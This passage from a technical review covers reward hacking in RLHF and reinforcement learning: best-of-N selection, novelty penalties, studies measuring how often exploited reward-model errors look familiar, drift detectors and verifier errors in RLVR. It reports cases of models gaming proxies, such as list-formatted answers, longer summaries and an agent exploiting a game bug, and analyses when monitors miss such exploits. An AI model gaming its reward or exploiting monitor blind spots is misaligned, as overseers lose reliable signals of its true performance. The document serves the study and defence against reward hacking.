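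Best-of-N sampling only changes how often each kind of answer is selected, because the original model writes every candidate. Gui and colleagues note that with 64 candidates, about half of the selected answers come from the top 1% by proxy score. If the reward model slightly overrates a common style, that style can dominate the selected answers even though the original model hasn't changed.

In tasks with many steps, small changes to each action can also add up. A walker who steps right 55% of the time, and left otherwise, will on average be 100 steps to the right after 1,000 steps. An unbiased walker ends up that far to the right less than once in a thousand walks. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compared penalties on a policy's choice of actions with penalties on its occupancy measure, which describes the situations it reaches and what it does in them. The occupancy penalty led to better true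 performance in every environment tested. In some environments, the researchers struggled to find an action penalty that both prevented reward hacking and allowed real improvement.

Yu and colleagues prefer to penalize individual outputs. They argue that limiting the whole distribution is too cautious, because it also holds back unfamiliar outputs that the reward model scores correctly. Using both checks would cover more cases, but an answer that the reward model overrates could pass both if it is already common.

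### The case for pessimism

A novelty penalty is a simple form of pessimism, which means acting on a low estimate of an option's value when that value is uncertain. Outputs can be unfamiliar in many more ways than they can be familiar, and a proxy has little data to correct its errors on unfamiliar ones. A powerful search without a penalty will therefore probably find the proxy's worst errors among unfamiliar outputs. Pessimism can be worthwhile without removing every error, as the example of 10,000 candidates shows.

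The main drawback of penalizing unfamiliar options is that it also rejects good ones. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) compared selection rules on math, multiple-choice and general instruction-following tasks. As the number of candidates rose to 1,024, ordinary best-of-N typically began to choose worse answers, while a pessimistic rule avoided this but stopped improving early. The distribution of rewards varied widely between prompts, and a rule that adjusted its degree of pessimism for each prompt did better than either fixed rule.

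A more ambitious approach represents uncertainty about the goal itself. The system keeps many hypotheses about what is valuable, gives each a probability, and maximizes the probability-weighted average of their values. AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that properly accounting for all our uncertainty this way would remove the Goodhart problem. Demski (2019) doubted this in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, because an average of slightly wrong goals is usually another slightly wrong goal.

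Demski accepts that uncertainty helps with regressional Goodhart if the system is calibrated, meaning that it learns from experience when its estimates are systematically too high. In the example with 10,000 candidates and the penalty, a score of 2.4 corresponds to an average true value of 2.0, while a score of 3.5 corresponds to only 1.1. A calibrated system would learn to prefer the lower score, but only after seeing the true values of enough high-scoring candidates. Audits, covered in a later section, would supply those values. Demski adds that calibration helps less with extremal Goodhart, because the system has rarely seen such cases.

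The usual guarantees for the averaging approach also assume that one of the hypotheses is correct. Armstrong replied that his method constructs the set of possible goals so that it includes the right one. The *AISC team report* (2023), a later study of the same question, is less optimistic, noting that initial probabilities are hard to specify and that the best-looking actions usually fall outside the designers' data, where the system relies most on those probabilities.

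A system that averages over several hypotheses about value can choose a bad plan even when one of the hypotheses is correct. Suppose it gives equal weight to three hypotheses. A familiar plan is worth 6 under all three, while a strange plan is worth 10, 10 and 0. The system chooses the strange plan because its average is higher, at 6.7, even if the third hypothesis is the true one. Armstrong answered that losses would be limited if the hypotheses assigned a disastrously low value to losing any important feature, since a low enough value under one hypothesis would outweigh the values under the others.

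Another commenter argued that the system would mostly choose familiar plans, because those rate well under many hypotheses. Where the hypotheses give conflicting ratings, the system would have reason to ask people for more information before acting. The true goal wouldn't need to be among the hypotheses, as long as some hypothesis rejected every plan that the true goal would reject. Demski replied that asking more questions eventually stops being worthwhile. After that, a strong search would look for strange plans that most of the remaining hypotheses rate extremely highly, and those hypotheses would override the rest.

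Both sides of this exchange expect the hypotheses to give similar estimates for familiar plans and different estimates for strange ones, which is a reason for pessimism about the strange ones. But if the hypotheses all come from the same biased ratings, their estimates for a familiar plan may all be too high, and taking the lowest would not help.

Demski also discusses quantilization, which limits the search itself. The system picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options drawn from a trusted source, instead of choosing the highest-scoring one. Any kind of option can then appear at most ten times as often as it does in that source, whether or not a detector recognizes it. In the example with the penalty, a random pick from the top 1,000 is a familiar error about 10% of the time, while the highest-scoring candidate almost always is one.

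This protection lowers the average true value of the pick, from 2.5 for the highest-scoring candidate to about 1.6 for the random one, because the overrated candidates in this example are still worth more the higher they score. If some of them were seriously harmful instead of merely overrated, the random pick could be the better choice.

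## How often exploited errors look familiar

A novelty penalty helps more when more of the exploited errors look unfamiliar. In the example with 10,000 candidates, half of the overrated candidates were familiar, but that share was an assumption. In real systems, the share varies with the kind of proxy, the detector and how hard the system optimizes.

### The share to measure

The most useful number would be the share of exploited errors that a detector rates as ordinary at a fixed false-alarm rate. Suppose a developer sets the threshold so that 5% of harmless outputs score above it. Then

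familiar share = P(novelty score ≤ threshold | exploited error)

If 60 of 200 exploited errors score at or below the threshold, the familiar share is 30%, and the detector catches the other 70%.

To measure this, a developer would draw random outputs from the optimized system, get a trustworthy judgment of each one's true value, keep those that the proxy clearly overrates, and count how many of these fall below the threshold. With 100 exploited errors, an estimate of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. If one output in ten were an exploited error, finding 100 of them would take about 1,000 judgments.

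In their main results, six studies from 2022 to 2026 report related quantities instead, so any estimate of the share has to be indirect. One of them reports AUROC, which doesn't determine the share by itself. If the novelty scores of harmless outputs and exploited errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, the conversion is:

| AUROC | Exploited errors missed at a 5% false-alarm rate |
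|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% |
| 0.60 | 90% |
| 0.75 | 76% |
| 0.90 | 43% |
| 0.95 | 25% |
| 0.99 | 5% |

Even a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 would miss almost half of the exploited errors. With other distributions, a detector with the same AUROC could miss anywhere from about 5% to all of them.

How often exploited errors look familiar also depends on what the detector compares outputs with. It could use the reward model's training data, which shows where the reward model had evidence, or the language model's outputs from before optimization, which are easier to collect. An output can be close to one of these sets and far from the other.

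### Lists, long summaries and missing numbers

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether an ensemble of reward models stops a language model from exploiting their errors. They trained a language model from scratch five times with different random seeds, then turned each of the five results into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and model size.

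The 25 models were about equally accurate on held-out test data, but they differed much more about which new outputs were best. Two reward models built on different copies picked different best outputs from 16 candidates more than half the time, both for chat answers and for summaries of Reddit posts. The models in an ensemble therefore disagree about many overrated answers. In best-of-N selection, summaries chosen by the average score of five reward models built on different copies beat the original language model's summaries in 90% of comparisons, compared with 85.3% for a typical single reward model.

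Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the reward models and looked for large changes in the outputs. They found five that the ensemble didn't prevent, because its members all rewarded them:

- Chat answers turned into lists. About 8% of the answers in the human preference data had a list format, compared with roughly 50% of answers after training against the ensemble. Training against three of its five members individually had the same effect.
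- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The same summaries also copied more from the original post. The measure of copying doubled, although longer summaries would raise it somewhat in any case.
- News summaries became shorter when the reward was for factual consistency.
- Those news summaries also left out numbers, which gave them fewer facts to get wrong.

Lists make up 8% of the preference data, so a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate could not flag every response just for being a list. Even if it used all its permitted false alarms on lists, it would let three in eight of them through. A list written after training should therefore often pass if it resembles the lists in the data in other ways.

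The lists a model writes after training may not resemble those in the preference data, however. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the outputs far from that data, into regions where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If so, the new lists are unfamiliar, and a distance-based detector might catch errors that an ensemble misses. They recommend further work on methods that explicitly represent distance from the preference data.

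In support of their explanation, lists were about as common among the answers people rejected as among those they preferred, so a simple liking for lists among the raters doesn't explain the change. But the main evidence is a count of list-formatted answers, not a measurement of how far each one lay from the data. As in the earlier example of answers that open with praise, a format can become six times as common without any single answer being unusual.

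Some of the other changes are probably easier to detect than others. The long summaries were much longer than the ones people had preferred, so a detector that measures length could flag many of them individually. A short news summary without numbers is harder to flag, since plenty of good summaries contain none. The ensemble missed both, so agreement among its members is weak evidence of whether an output is familiar.

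These counts don't measure exploited errors either. Some of the new lists may have been good answers. The 8% comes from a different language model's answers, so the rate at the start of training may have been different.

The choice of judge also affects how much reward hacking an evaluation finds. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the trained language models with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy, and with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not learned from that data. They found more reward hacking with PaLM 2. A judge trained on the same data can share the proxy's mistakes, including those that come from biased raters.

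### Evidence that unfamiliar answers do most of the damage

*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that reward models go wrong mainly on answers unlike their training data. The researchers used a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. It labeled 30,000 training examples for smaller reward models, and the researchers then trained a language model against the smaller ones. Because the gold model can score any answer, they could easily check the smaller models' errors.

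The novelty test works on tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Each small reward model has an extra output that learned to predict the next token in the model's training answers. An answer counts as unsupported if it contains even one token that this predictor rules out at that point.

Dai and colleagues collected the answers that the language model wrote during training and paired each with the original model's answer to the same prompt. They then checked how often the small reward model and the gold model preferred the same answer in a pair, which guessing would achieve 50% of the time. The two models agreed on 75.9% of pairs with supported answers, but only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones.

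Familiar answers were still misranked about 24% of the time, compared with 42% for unfamiliar ones. The share of errors that looked familiar depends on how common unfamiliar answers were, and they became more common as training went on. The table applies these two error rates to three possible shares of unfamiliar answers.

| Answers that are unsupported | Misranked pairs that look familiar | Correctly ranked pairs that the test flags |
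|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 16% |
| 50% | 37% | 43% |
| 80% | 13% | 75% |

Familiar answers account for most errors until unfamiliar answers make up about 37% of all answers. Most errors early in training therefore probably look familiar, even though an unfamiliar answer is more likely to be wrong.

The test's false-alarm rate, shown in the last column, is far above 5%. For the middle row, dropping alarms at random until the rate fell to 5% would leave the test catching only about 7% of the misranked pairs. Ranking answers by their number of unsupported tokens might do better.

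Not all of these ranking errors are exploited errors. In some pairs, the small reward model may have underrated the new answer. Training favors answers that the reward model scores highly, so overrated answers probably make up most of the later errors.

Two other results suggest that the exploited errors were mostly unfamiliar. The reward model's accuracy on supported answers was 75.9%, about the same as on its ordinary test set. If training had steered the language model toward familiar-looking errors, accuracy on supported answers should have fallen. This comparison is rough, because the 75.9% is an average over all of training and the test set contains different kinds of pairs.

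Dai and colleagues got a stronger result by changing the training method. They gave every unsupported token the lowest possible value and left the estimates for supported tokens alone. The gold model's score then kept rising along with the small reward model's. With most other methods, including ordinary training and ensembles, the gold score eventually fell while the small model's kept rising. In this setting, penalizing unfamiliar answers was enough to prevent the decline.

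However, the setting leaves out some of the main causes of familiar-looking errors. The gold model is right by definition, so its biases don't count as errors, and its standard never changes. A small reward model trained on ratings from biased people could make familiar-looking errors that this experiment would score as correct. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a well-trained reward model, and that one that failed to learn people's preferences could also mislead a language model. The results are good evidence about errors caused by too little data, but they can't show how common familiar-looking errors are when people supply the ratings.

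### Outliers in a compressed representation

A detector may also find exploited errors more easily if the reward model discards irrelevant information. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained a reward model to keep only what helps predict human preferences. If X is the answer, Y is the preference label and S is the reward model's compressed representation, the training objective is to maximize

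I(S; Y) − β · I(X; S | Y)

where I measures how much information two quantities share. The first term rewards the representation for predicting the label. The second penalizes any other information about the answer that it carries, and β sets the strength of this penalty.

Miao and colleagues compared the answers of four language models before and after training against a reward model. Using compressed representations of the answers, they measured each later answer's Mahalanobis distance from the earlier ones. Across fifteen datasets, they found that exploited answers were clear outliers, while the other later answers stayed close to the earlier ones.

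Their alarm nearly provides the missing share of exploited answers that look familiar. If the earlier representations follow a bell-shaped distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which turns each distance into a probability. The alarm flags answers so far out that an ordinary answer would be flagged less than 1% of the time. Counting the exploited answers that escape the alarm would give the familiar share. The main results instead plot the share of all new answers that it flags, which stays low at first and then rises sharply during training.

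The real false-alarm rate may also be higher than 1%. Miao and colleagues removed earlier answers that lay far from the rest before fitting the distance, to make the distribution closer to bell-shaped. The remaining answers are closer together, so some of the removed ones would probably set off the alarm even though nothing is wrong with them.

The pattern was much less clear in a standard reward model, where the answers were more scattered and outliers were not reliably exploited. Miao and colleagues show this in a two-dimensional plot, without error rates. The plot is direct evidence only of false alarms, not of missed exploits. But to keep false alarms at 5%, a developer would have to raise the threshold to allow for the harmless outliers, which would let more exploited answers pass.

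An exploited answer can also look strange or familiar depending on how the detector measures distance. On the same compressed representations, Mahalanobis distance separated exploited answers from the others, but with ordinary straight-line distance the two groups overlapped heavily. Cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two representations, was close to zero for all the answers.

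#### How the labels favor conspicuous errors

Miao and colleagues used GPT-4 to identify exploited answers, with guidelines based on known kinds of reward hacking, including excessive caution, missing the point of the question, and wordy or repetitive text. These patterns are often conspicuous, so the procedure could easily exclude exploited answers that look ordinary.

GPT-4's labels could greatly understate the share of exploited answers that look familiar. Suppose 60 of 100 exploited answers are conspicuous and 40 look familiar. If GPT-4 identifies 90% of the conspicuous answers and 10% of the familiar-looking ones, it labels 54 and 4 respectively. Only 7% of the labeled exploits then look familiar, although the true figure is 40%. The exploits it missed would count as normal answers, which would make normal answers seem to stay close to the old ones.

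Whether an error looks unusual also depends on the data it is compared with. The language models first learned from conversations with ChatGPT, while the reward models learned from preference data collected by Anthropic. A needlessly cautious refusal might be rare among a language model's early answers but common in preference data about avoiding harm. It would then be an outlier by this measure even though it resembled the training data of the reward model that overrated it.

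The results of penalizing outliers support the view that many of the remaining exploits were unusual. With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adding a distance penalty to the compressed reward model helped most on prompts about avoiding harm, where some reward hacking had persisted. GPT-4 preferred answers from the model trained with the penalty in 39.2% of comparisons and answers from the model trained without it in 16.3%, with the rest tied. On prompts about helpfulness, where Miao and colleagues saw no explicit reward hacking left, the figures were 28.2% and 24.2%. Because GPT-4 was again the judge, these results would not reveal familiar-looking errors that it missed.

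### Can staying closer to the data make exploitation worse?

*Pessimism's Paradox* reports that language models whose answers were closer to a reward model's training data exploited it more. If that held generally, familiar-looking errors would be a serious problem. The experiment compared three strengths of the setting that keeps a language model near its starting point, then trained each version on grade-school math problems against an ensemble of three reward models.

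As the setting grew stronger, the average cosine distance from the reward model's training data fell from about 0.175 to 0.163, while the measure of damage from reward hacking rose from 31.1 to 43.0 and then to 145.8.

This is weak evidence, partly because there were only three versions. Three unrelated numbers fall in a given order one time in six, so the paper's perfect correlation could easily be chance. The paper nevertheless reports it as statistically significant.

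The damage measure is also hard to interpret. It compares the relative change in the proxy reward with the relative change in the share of problems solved correctly, and adds up the periods when the proxy's change is larger. By the paper's formula, true performance had improved more than the proxy for most of the training, which is the opposite of what reward hacking would produce. In one version the difference reached about −3 million. This could happen if the starting accuracy was recorded as zero, since the formula would then divide by a tiny constant.

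The distances describe answers from before the language models trained against the ensemble, so they don't show whether the answers that later exploited it were familiar. This is the most important problem for estimating what share of exploited errors look familiar. The paper even concludes that answers leaving the reward model's training distribution are to blame, although its measurements show answers moving closer to that distribution.

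*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compares the hidden states of the language model being trained, which are the internal numbers it computes while processing a prompt and answer. Two answers with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than two with different labels, and the difference grew in later layers. Answers with similar hidden states also received similar rewards.

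Huang and colleagues therefore fed these hidden states into the reward model and kept updating part of it as the language model changed. The reward model's accuracy on test pairs rose from 72.3% to 77.4% with one language model and to 78.6% with another. This suggests hidden states contain information about quality that an ordinary reward model misses.

The comparison sorts answers by whether people preferred them, not by whether they exploited the reward model, so it can't be used to estimate what share of exploited errors look familiar. The method may also handle familiar errors poorly, because it builds its new training pairs from the answers that the reward model scores highest and lowest. If the reward model scores a familiar kind of answer far too high, the update may treat that answer as a good example.

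### Hand-written rewards

Exploited errors also occur when the proxy is a hand-written formula. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on flawed rewards in simulations of traffic, epidemic control, blood-sugar management and a video game. One traffic reward measured average speed, although the aim was to shorten commutes. Small policy networks learned to merge a car onto a highway. Larger ones learned to stop the car before it merged, which kept the highway traffic moving quickly but left the car's passengers stuck.

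Pan and colleagues then tested whether a detector could recognize bad policies without access to the true reward. They gave it a trusted policy that performed acceptably. At regular points in a simulation, the detector compared how likely the trusted policy and a new policy were to take each action in the same situation. It rated the new policy as more suspicious when the difference was greater.

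Two detectors averaged the difference between action probabilities over a whole run, one using Jensen–Shannon divergence and the other Hellinger distance. A third used the range of the Hellinger distance, the gap between its largest and smallest values during the run. The table gives the AUROC of each detector.

| Flaw in the reward | Policies (bad ones) | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
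|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merging: one goal has too little weight | 10 (7) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Highway merging: only part of the road counts | 16 (9) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Highway merging: speed replaces commute time | 23 (7) | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Highway bottleneck: one goal has too little weight | 12 (9) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Epidemic control: political cost is left out | 13 (6) | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.88 |

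Every detector fell below 0.60 on at least one task (the 0.60 in the last row is 0.595 before rounding). Under the normal-distribution assumption used earlier, a detector with the best result in the table, 0.89, would miss about 47% of bad policies at a 5% false-alarm rate, and one with the worst, 0.45, would miss about 97%.

These conversions are only illustrations, because the samples are too small to measure a 5% false-alarm rate. The bottleneck task had three acceptable policies, so one false alarm gives a rate of 33%. Changing the order of one good and one bad policy would move the task's AUROC by almost 4 percentage points.

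The paper's F-1 scores also make the detectors look better than they are. An F-1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of bad policies caught. On the merging task where one goal had too little weight, all three detectors had a best score of 0.824. Since seven of the ten policies were bad, flagging all ten would also score 0.824.

In the epidemic task, a bad policy could look ordinary on average. The policy chose each day whether to tighten, relax or maintain social-distancing rules. The larger policies tightened them early, before clear signs of infection appeared, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low but could be politically damaging. None of those daily actions is strange in itself. Detection using the average difference from the trusted policy worked poorly, while detection using the range of differences reached 0.88, possibly because the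 bad policies differed sharply from the trusted one on only a few days and averaging over the whole run hid this.

Choosing the best detector for each task would give AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.89, but to choose it, a developer would already need to know which policies were bad. The test was also easier than real monitoring in one respect, because Pan and colleagues left out policies whose true performance was ambiguous. Each detector also had data from whole runs of a policy, whereas a detector for chat answers often has only a single output.

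Some exploits of hand-written rewards would be much easier to notice. In the video game, one flawed reward encouraged a plane to survive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that kept the plane motionless at the start of the level while the game continued. Anyone who watched a few seconds of play would see that something was wrong.

### When people or automatic checkers are the proxy

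When people approve outputs directly, they reject many of the errors that look strange. For example, reviewers might see 100 bad answers that look strange and 100 that look ordinary. If they reject 90 of the strange ones and 30 of the ordinary ones, they approve 10 strange and 70 ordinary answers, so about 88% of the approved errors look ordinary. If a language model is trained on these approvals, most of the errors it is rewarded for will look ordinary.

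The numbers are invented, but the filtering should occur whenever strangeness makes people suspicious. A detector may still pick up differences that people miss, such as unusual combinations of words in a fluent false answer. An answer that seems odd to a reviewer can also have ordinary internal features.

An automatic checker, such as a set of tests for a computer program, accepts any program that passes, however strange the code, so it doesn't filter out strange-looking errors. How familiar the exploits look then depends more on where the search starts. A language model trained on human code may write an exploit that looks like normal code, while nothing steers a random search toward such code.

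### What to expect in each setting

When a language model optimizes a learned reward model without restraint, familiar errors probably dominate early and unfamiliar ones later. Dai and colleagues' accuracies imply that the changeover comes when unfamiliar answers make up a little over a third of the total. Biased raters would delay it, because they add familiar errors of a kind that their experiment could not contain. Miao and colleagues' results also suggest that errors are conspicuous late in training, at least among the kinds that GPT-4 checked for. With a strong novelty penalty, most of the remaining errors should look familiar, as in the example with 10,000 candidates.

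For hand-written rewards, the share of exploited errors that look familiar seems to depend heavily on the task. Pan and colleagues' results are consistent with a detector that misses about half of the bad policies in one simulation and nearly all of them in another. When people approve the outputs themselves, familiar-looking errors probably make up a large majority of the errors that get through, but the argument for this is based on how reviewers filter answers, not on a measured rate.

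## Detection with fresh labels and audits

The correct labels of a few recent cases can often reveal a changed rule, which a novelty score cannot. The classifier that learned the old blood-pressure threshold perfectly misclassifies 14% of adults under the new guideline. A random sample of 20 adults, labeled under that guideline, would therefore include at least one of its errors with probability 1 − 0.86²⁰, or 95%. The proof that rules out detection from inputs alone doesn't apply here, because the detector now receives pairs of inputs and labels, and the distribution of pairs has changed.

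Some labels arrive without extra effort, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. When they don't, developers can run an audit, a check that reveals the true label or value of a chosen case.

### Monitoring the error rate

The simplest way to use fresh labels is to track how often the model is wrong. Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced a method for this that researchers call DDM. After the i-th labeled case, it computes the model's error rate so far, pᵢ, and the standard deviation of that rate:

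sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

DDM stores the values of pᵢ and sᵢ from the point where their sum was lowest as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and declares drift at p_min + 3s_min. The developer then trains a new model on the cases that arrived after the warning. If the error rate falls back before reaching the drift level, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made errors on 10% of 1,000 labeled cases, its lowest error rate so far. Then s_min is 0.95 percentage points, and the drift level is about 12.8%. If the rule changes and the model starts to err on 30% of new cases, DDM typically gives a warning after about 50 more labels and declares drift after about 100. With a stable history of 10,000 cases, it would need about 310 labels to declare drift, because the old cases dilute the new errors.

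*Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing* (Bifet and Gavaldà, 2007) avoids this dilution with ADWIN, a method that keeps a window of recent results and adjusts its length to the observed rate of change. ADWIN signals drift if the average error in an older part of the window differs too much from that in a newer part. Bifet and Gavaldà prove limits on its rates of false alarms and missed changes.

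Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial streams. In one, all the correct labels reversed halfway through while the inputs kept the same distribution, so no label-free detector could have done better than guessing. A decision tree that learned from the whole stream ended with an error rate of 49.0%, compared with 8.1% when DDM discarded the outdated cases. For a neural network, the rates were 48.9% without DDM and 1.9% with it. On census records from a single point in time, where the rule linking inputs to labels should have been stable, DDM never declared drift.

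The error rate can also rise because the mix of classes has changed. In the clinic example, the classifier's error rate rose from 15% to 19% when the disease became rarer, although the test worked as well as before on both ill and healthy people. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) therefore monitor the error rates for ill and healthy people separately. In their experiments, this avoided the extra false alarms raised by detectors based on the overall error rate.

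A model that keeps learning can adapt to a change before its monitor detects it. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied a monitor that adds up excess errors until they cross a threshold. With a single decision tree that had no special mechanism for handling drift, the monitor detected 932 of 1,080 changes. With a forest of trees that adapts quickly, it detected none, because the forest recovered before enough errors had accumulated. In a separate simulation, the monitor detected about 92% of changes that raised the forest's error rate by 33 percentage points but 4% of those that raised it by 50, because the forest adapted faster to larger changes. ADWIN, which compares parts of a window instead of accumulating errors, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 changes with the same kind of forest.

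### Labels that arrive late or never

DDM assumes that feedback follows each decision. Suppose the system in the first example handles 100 cases a day. With immediate labels, DDM would declare drift about a day after the rule changed. If each label took 30 days to arrive, DDM would declare drift on about day 31, after 3,100 decisions under the new rule and about 620 more errors than usual. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this waiting period as the time when drift is most likely to occur undetected.

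Late labels may also describe a rule that no longer holds. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) compares the delay with the time a rule takes to change. If a rule changes gradually over 10,000 cases, labels that arrive 2,500 cases late are still useful. If they arrive 20,000 cases late, the new rule has completely replaced the one that produced them, so a model retrained on them would already be out of date.

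Some labels never arrive because of the model's own decisions. Prati and de Faria give the example of a lender, who learns whether accepted applicants repay but not whether rejected ones would have. If the model begins rejecting reliable borrowers, repayment records won't show it. To fill such gaps, they weight each unlabeled case's possible labels by the probabilities the model gives them. The accuracy of the resulting estimate depends on those probabilities, which concept shift can easily make wrong.

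Developers who expect long delays can prepare by testing a model on simulated changes. In *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) simulate how the data arise, then strengthen or weaken chosen relationships until the model's performance falls below an acceptable level. Developers can use this method to identify which changes would be dangerous, but not to detect whether any has happened.

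*Mining Drifting Data Streams on a Budget* (2021) warns that a drift detector given too few labels may never raise an alarm or may raise alarms at random.

### Telling a changed rule from changed inputs

Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness and Necessity of Supervised Concept Drift Detection*, treat the time T of a case as a random variable alongside its input X and label Y. They prove that there is no real drift exactly when Y and T are independent given X, which means that the date doesn't help to predict the label once the input is known. A blood pressure of 135/85 counted as normal in 2016 and as high in 2018, so the date does help to predict its label.

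Drift in the inputs means that the inputs X and time T are not independent. A universal detector exists for this kind of drift. Given enough data, it can distinguish drift from no drift whatever the distributions are. The same method works on pairs of inputs and labels. Hinder and colleagues proved that the distribution of pairs changes only if the distribution of inputs changes, the rule linking inputs to labels changes, or both do. So if the inputs haven't changed, detecting a change in the pairs shows that the rule has changed. Labels completely solve this case, in which label-free detectors can only guess.

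When the inputs may have changed too, no single detector can determine for all kinds of data whether the rule also changed. Detailed measurements almost never repeat exactly, so a test has to compare the labels of similar inputs from different times and assume something about how much the rule can vary between those inputs. Hinder and colleagues cite a proof that, without such assumptions, no test of whether labels depend on time once the inputs are accounted for has useful power.

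Tracking a model's error rate can also miss concept shift. Suppose a classifier can only choose a cut-off and predict disease above it, and there are nine equally common readings. Everyone with a reading above the fifth is ill, and so is everyone with the second-lowest. The best cut-off is just above the fifth reading, and it gets one reading in nine wrong. Now suppose that people with the second-lowest reading become healthy and people with the third-lowest become ill. The rule has changed for two readings, but the best cut-off and its error rate are the same.

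Such cases must exist because there are 512 ways to label nine readings, but ten distinct cut-offs and ten possible numbers of errors make at most 100 combinations. Hinder and colleagues use a similar count to prove that the same thing can happen with any two-class model of limited flexibility.

The error rate can also change when the rule doesn't. Suppose that only people with medium readings are ill. As long as all patients have low or medium readings, a cut-off between the two classifies everyone correctly. If patients with high readings start to arrive, the classifier gets all of them wrong. An alarm here would still be useful to a developer who wants to know whether the model is failing. A constant error rate while the rule changes is more worrying, because the model may now be wrong about different people.

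#### How detectors did in practice

Hinder and colleagues tested these ideas on streams of 1,500 cases with changes at known times. They first shuffled real records to remove any unknown changes, then changed the rule by switching labels. They divided each stream into twelve parts. Seven followed no change, four followed a change in the inputs only, and one followed a change in both the rule and the inputs. The table shows the average number of parts of each kind that contained an alarm over 200 runs with electricity-price data.

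| Detector | No change (of 7) | Inputs only (of 4) | Rule and inputs (of 1) | F-1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDM with a nearest-neighbor model | 5.38 | 3.58 | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| KSWIN with a rule-learning model | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| ShapeDD, which doesn't use labels | 0.21 | 2.10 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

DDM caught nearly every change in the rule, but mostly because it raised alarms almost everywhere. KSWIN, which compares recent errors with earlier ones, did much better here, but its F-1 score with the same model ranged from 0.00 on one artificial stream to 0.99 on another.

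Hinder and colleagues regard ShapeDD's results as a reason to add label-free detectors to label-based ones. They recommend using a label-free detector to find times when something may have changed, then testing the rule with labels. However, ShapeDD could find the change in the rule only because the inputs changed at the same time. The procedure could save labels when the inputs and the rule change together, but it would miss a change in the rule alone unless the first detector also monitored labels.

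A further experiment measured how false alarms affect accuracy by resetting models at regular intervals on streams of 1,000 cases with no drift. Models that were reset more often were less accurate, because each reset discarded useful training.

### Why a training record can't reveal accepted errors

A similar limit applies when a language model learns from a verifier, an automatic checker such as a set of tests for a program. The model receives a reward of 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. Training therefore produces many labels, but they show whether the verifier accepted each answer, which can differ from whether the answer is correct.

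*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) against a fixed verifier that accepts all correct answers and some wrong ones. Let G be the probability that the model gives a correct answer, and H the probability that it gives a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. Training rewards both kinds of answer equally and increases the total acceptance rate, p = G + H.

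Correctness can fall as acceptance rises. Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of answers and half of those are wrong, so 40% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 82% while the wrong share of accepted answers rises to 53%, only 38.5% of answers are correct. An increase in the wrong share can also lead to further increases, because wrong answers influence training more when they are more common. In the simplest example from Moya and colleagues, a prompt has one correct answer, one wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and one that it rejects. Training then makes the more common of the two accepted answers even more common relative to the other.

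#### The same record with or without errors

The training record contains every prompt, answer and verifier decision, along with the model's parameters and gradients. Two training runs could have the same starting model, verifier and random choices, even though every accepted answer is correct in one run and some are wrong in the other.

Both runs begin with the same model, so with the same random choices they choose the same prompt, produce the same answer, receive the same reward from the verifier, and make the same training update. The next step therefore starts from the same model in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to every later step. Because the two records are identical for every set of random choices, they have the same probability distribution. As in the earlier proof about inputs, any monitor that uses only this record has a detection rate equal to its false-alarm rate.

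Knowing that errors exist doesn't reveal which answers are wrong. Suppose some accepted answers are correct and the rest are wrong, and in a second case the two groups are swapped. If the record is the same in both cases, a monitor makes the same guess about each accepted answer, and that guess is right in one case and wrong in the other. Its error rate is therefore at least 50% in at least one case.

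The swap also limits what a developer can do about the errors. Suppose a controller adjusts each training update using only the record, and is meant to reduce accepted errors without reducing correct answers. If it makes one group of accepted answers rarer, it succeeds when those answers are wrong. After the swap, those answers are correct, so the same adjustment fails. No controller that uses only the record can guarantee success in both cases.

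This limit applies to penalties on KL divergence from the original model, since they don't depend on which answers are correct. Moya and colleagues illustrate the limit in a small simulation with a different penalty, on the size of the reward gradient. Without the penalty, training always favored one group of accepted answers. It therefore met the goal at every recorded time if that group was correct, and never if the other group was. With the strongest penalty, it never met the goal in the first case and met it less than 25% of the time in the second.

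These results rule out a guarantee, but detection can still succeed on a particular task. A developer who knows something about correct answers beyond the verifier's decisions can exclude some possibilities. For example, if correct programs never contain a list of the test answers, the developer can reject any program that does.

### Correcting training with audits

An audit provides the missing information by revealing whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use audits to estimate ∇H, the change in the model's parameters that would increase accepted errors fastest. They then add a correction to each update:

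correction = −λP∇H

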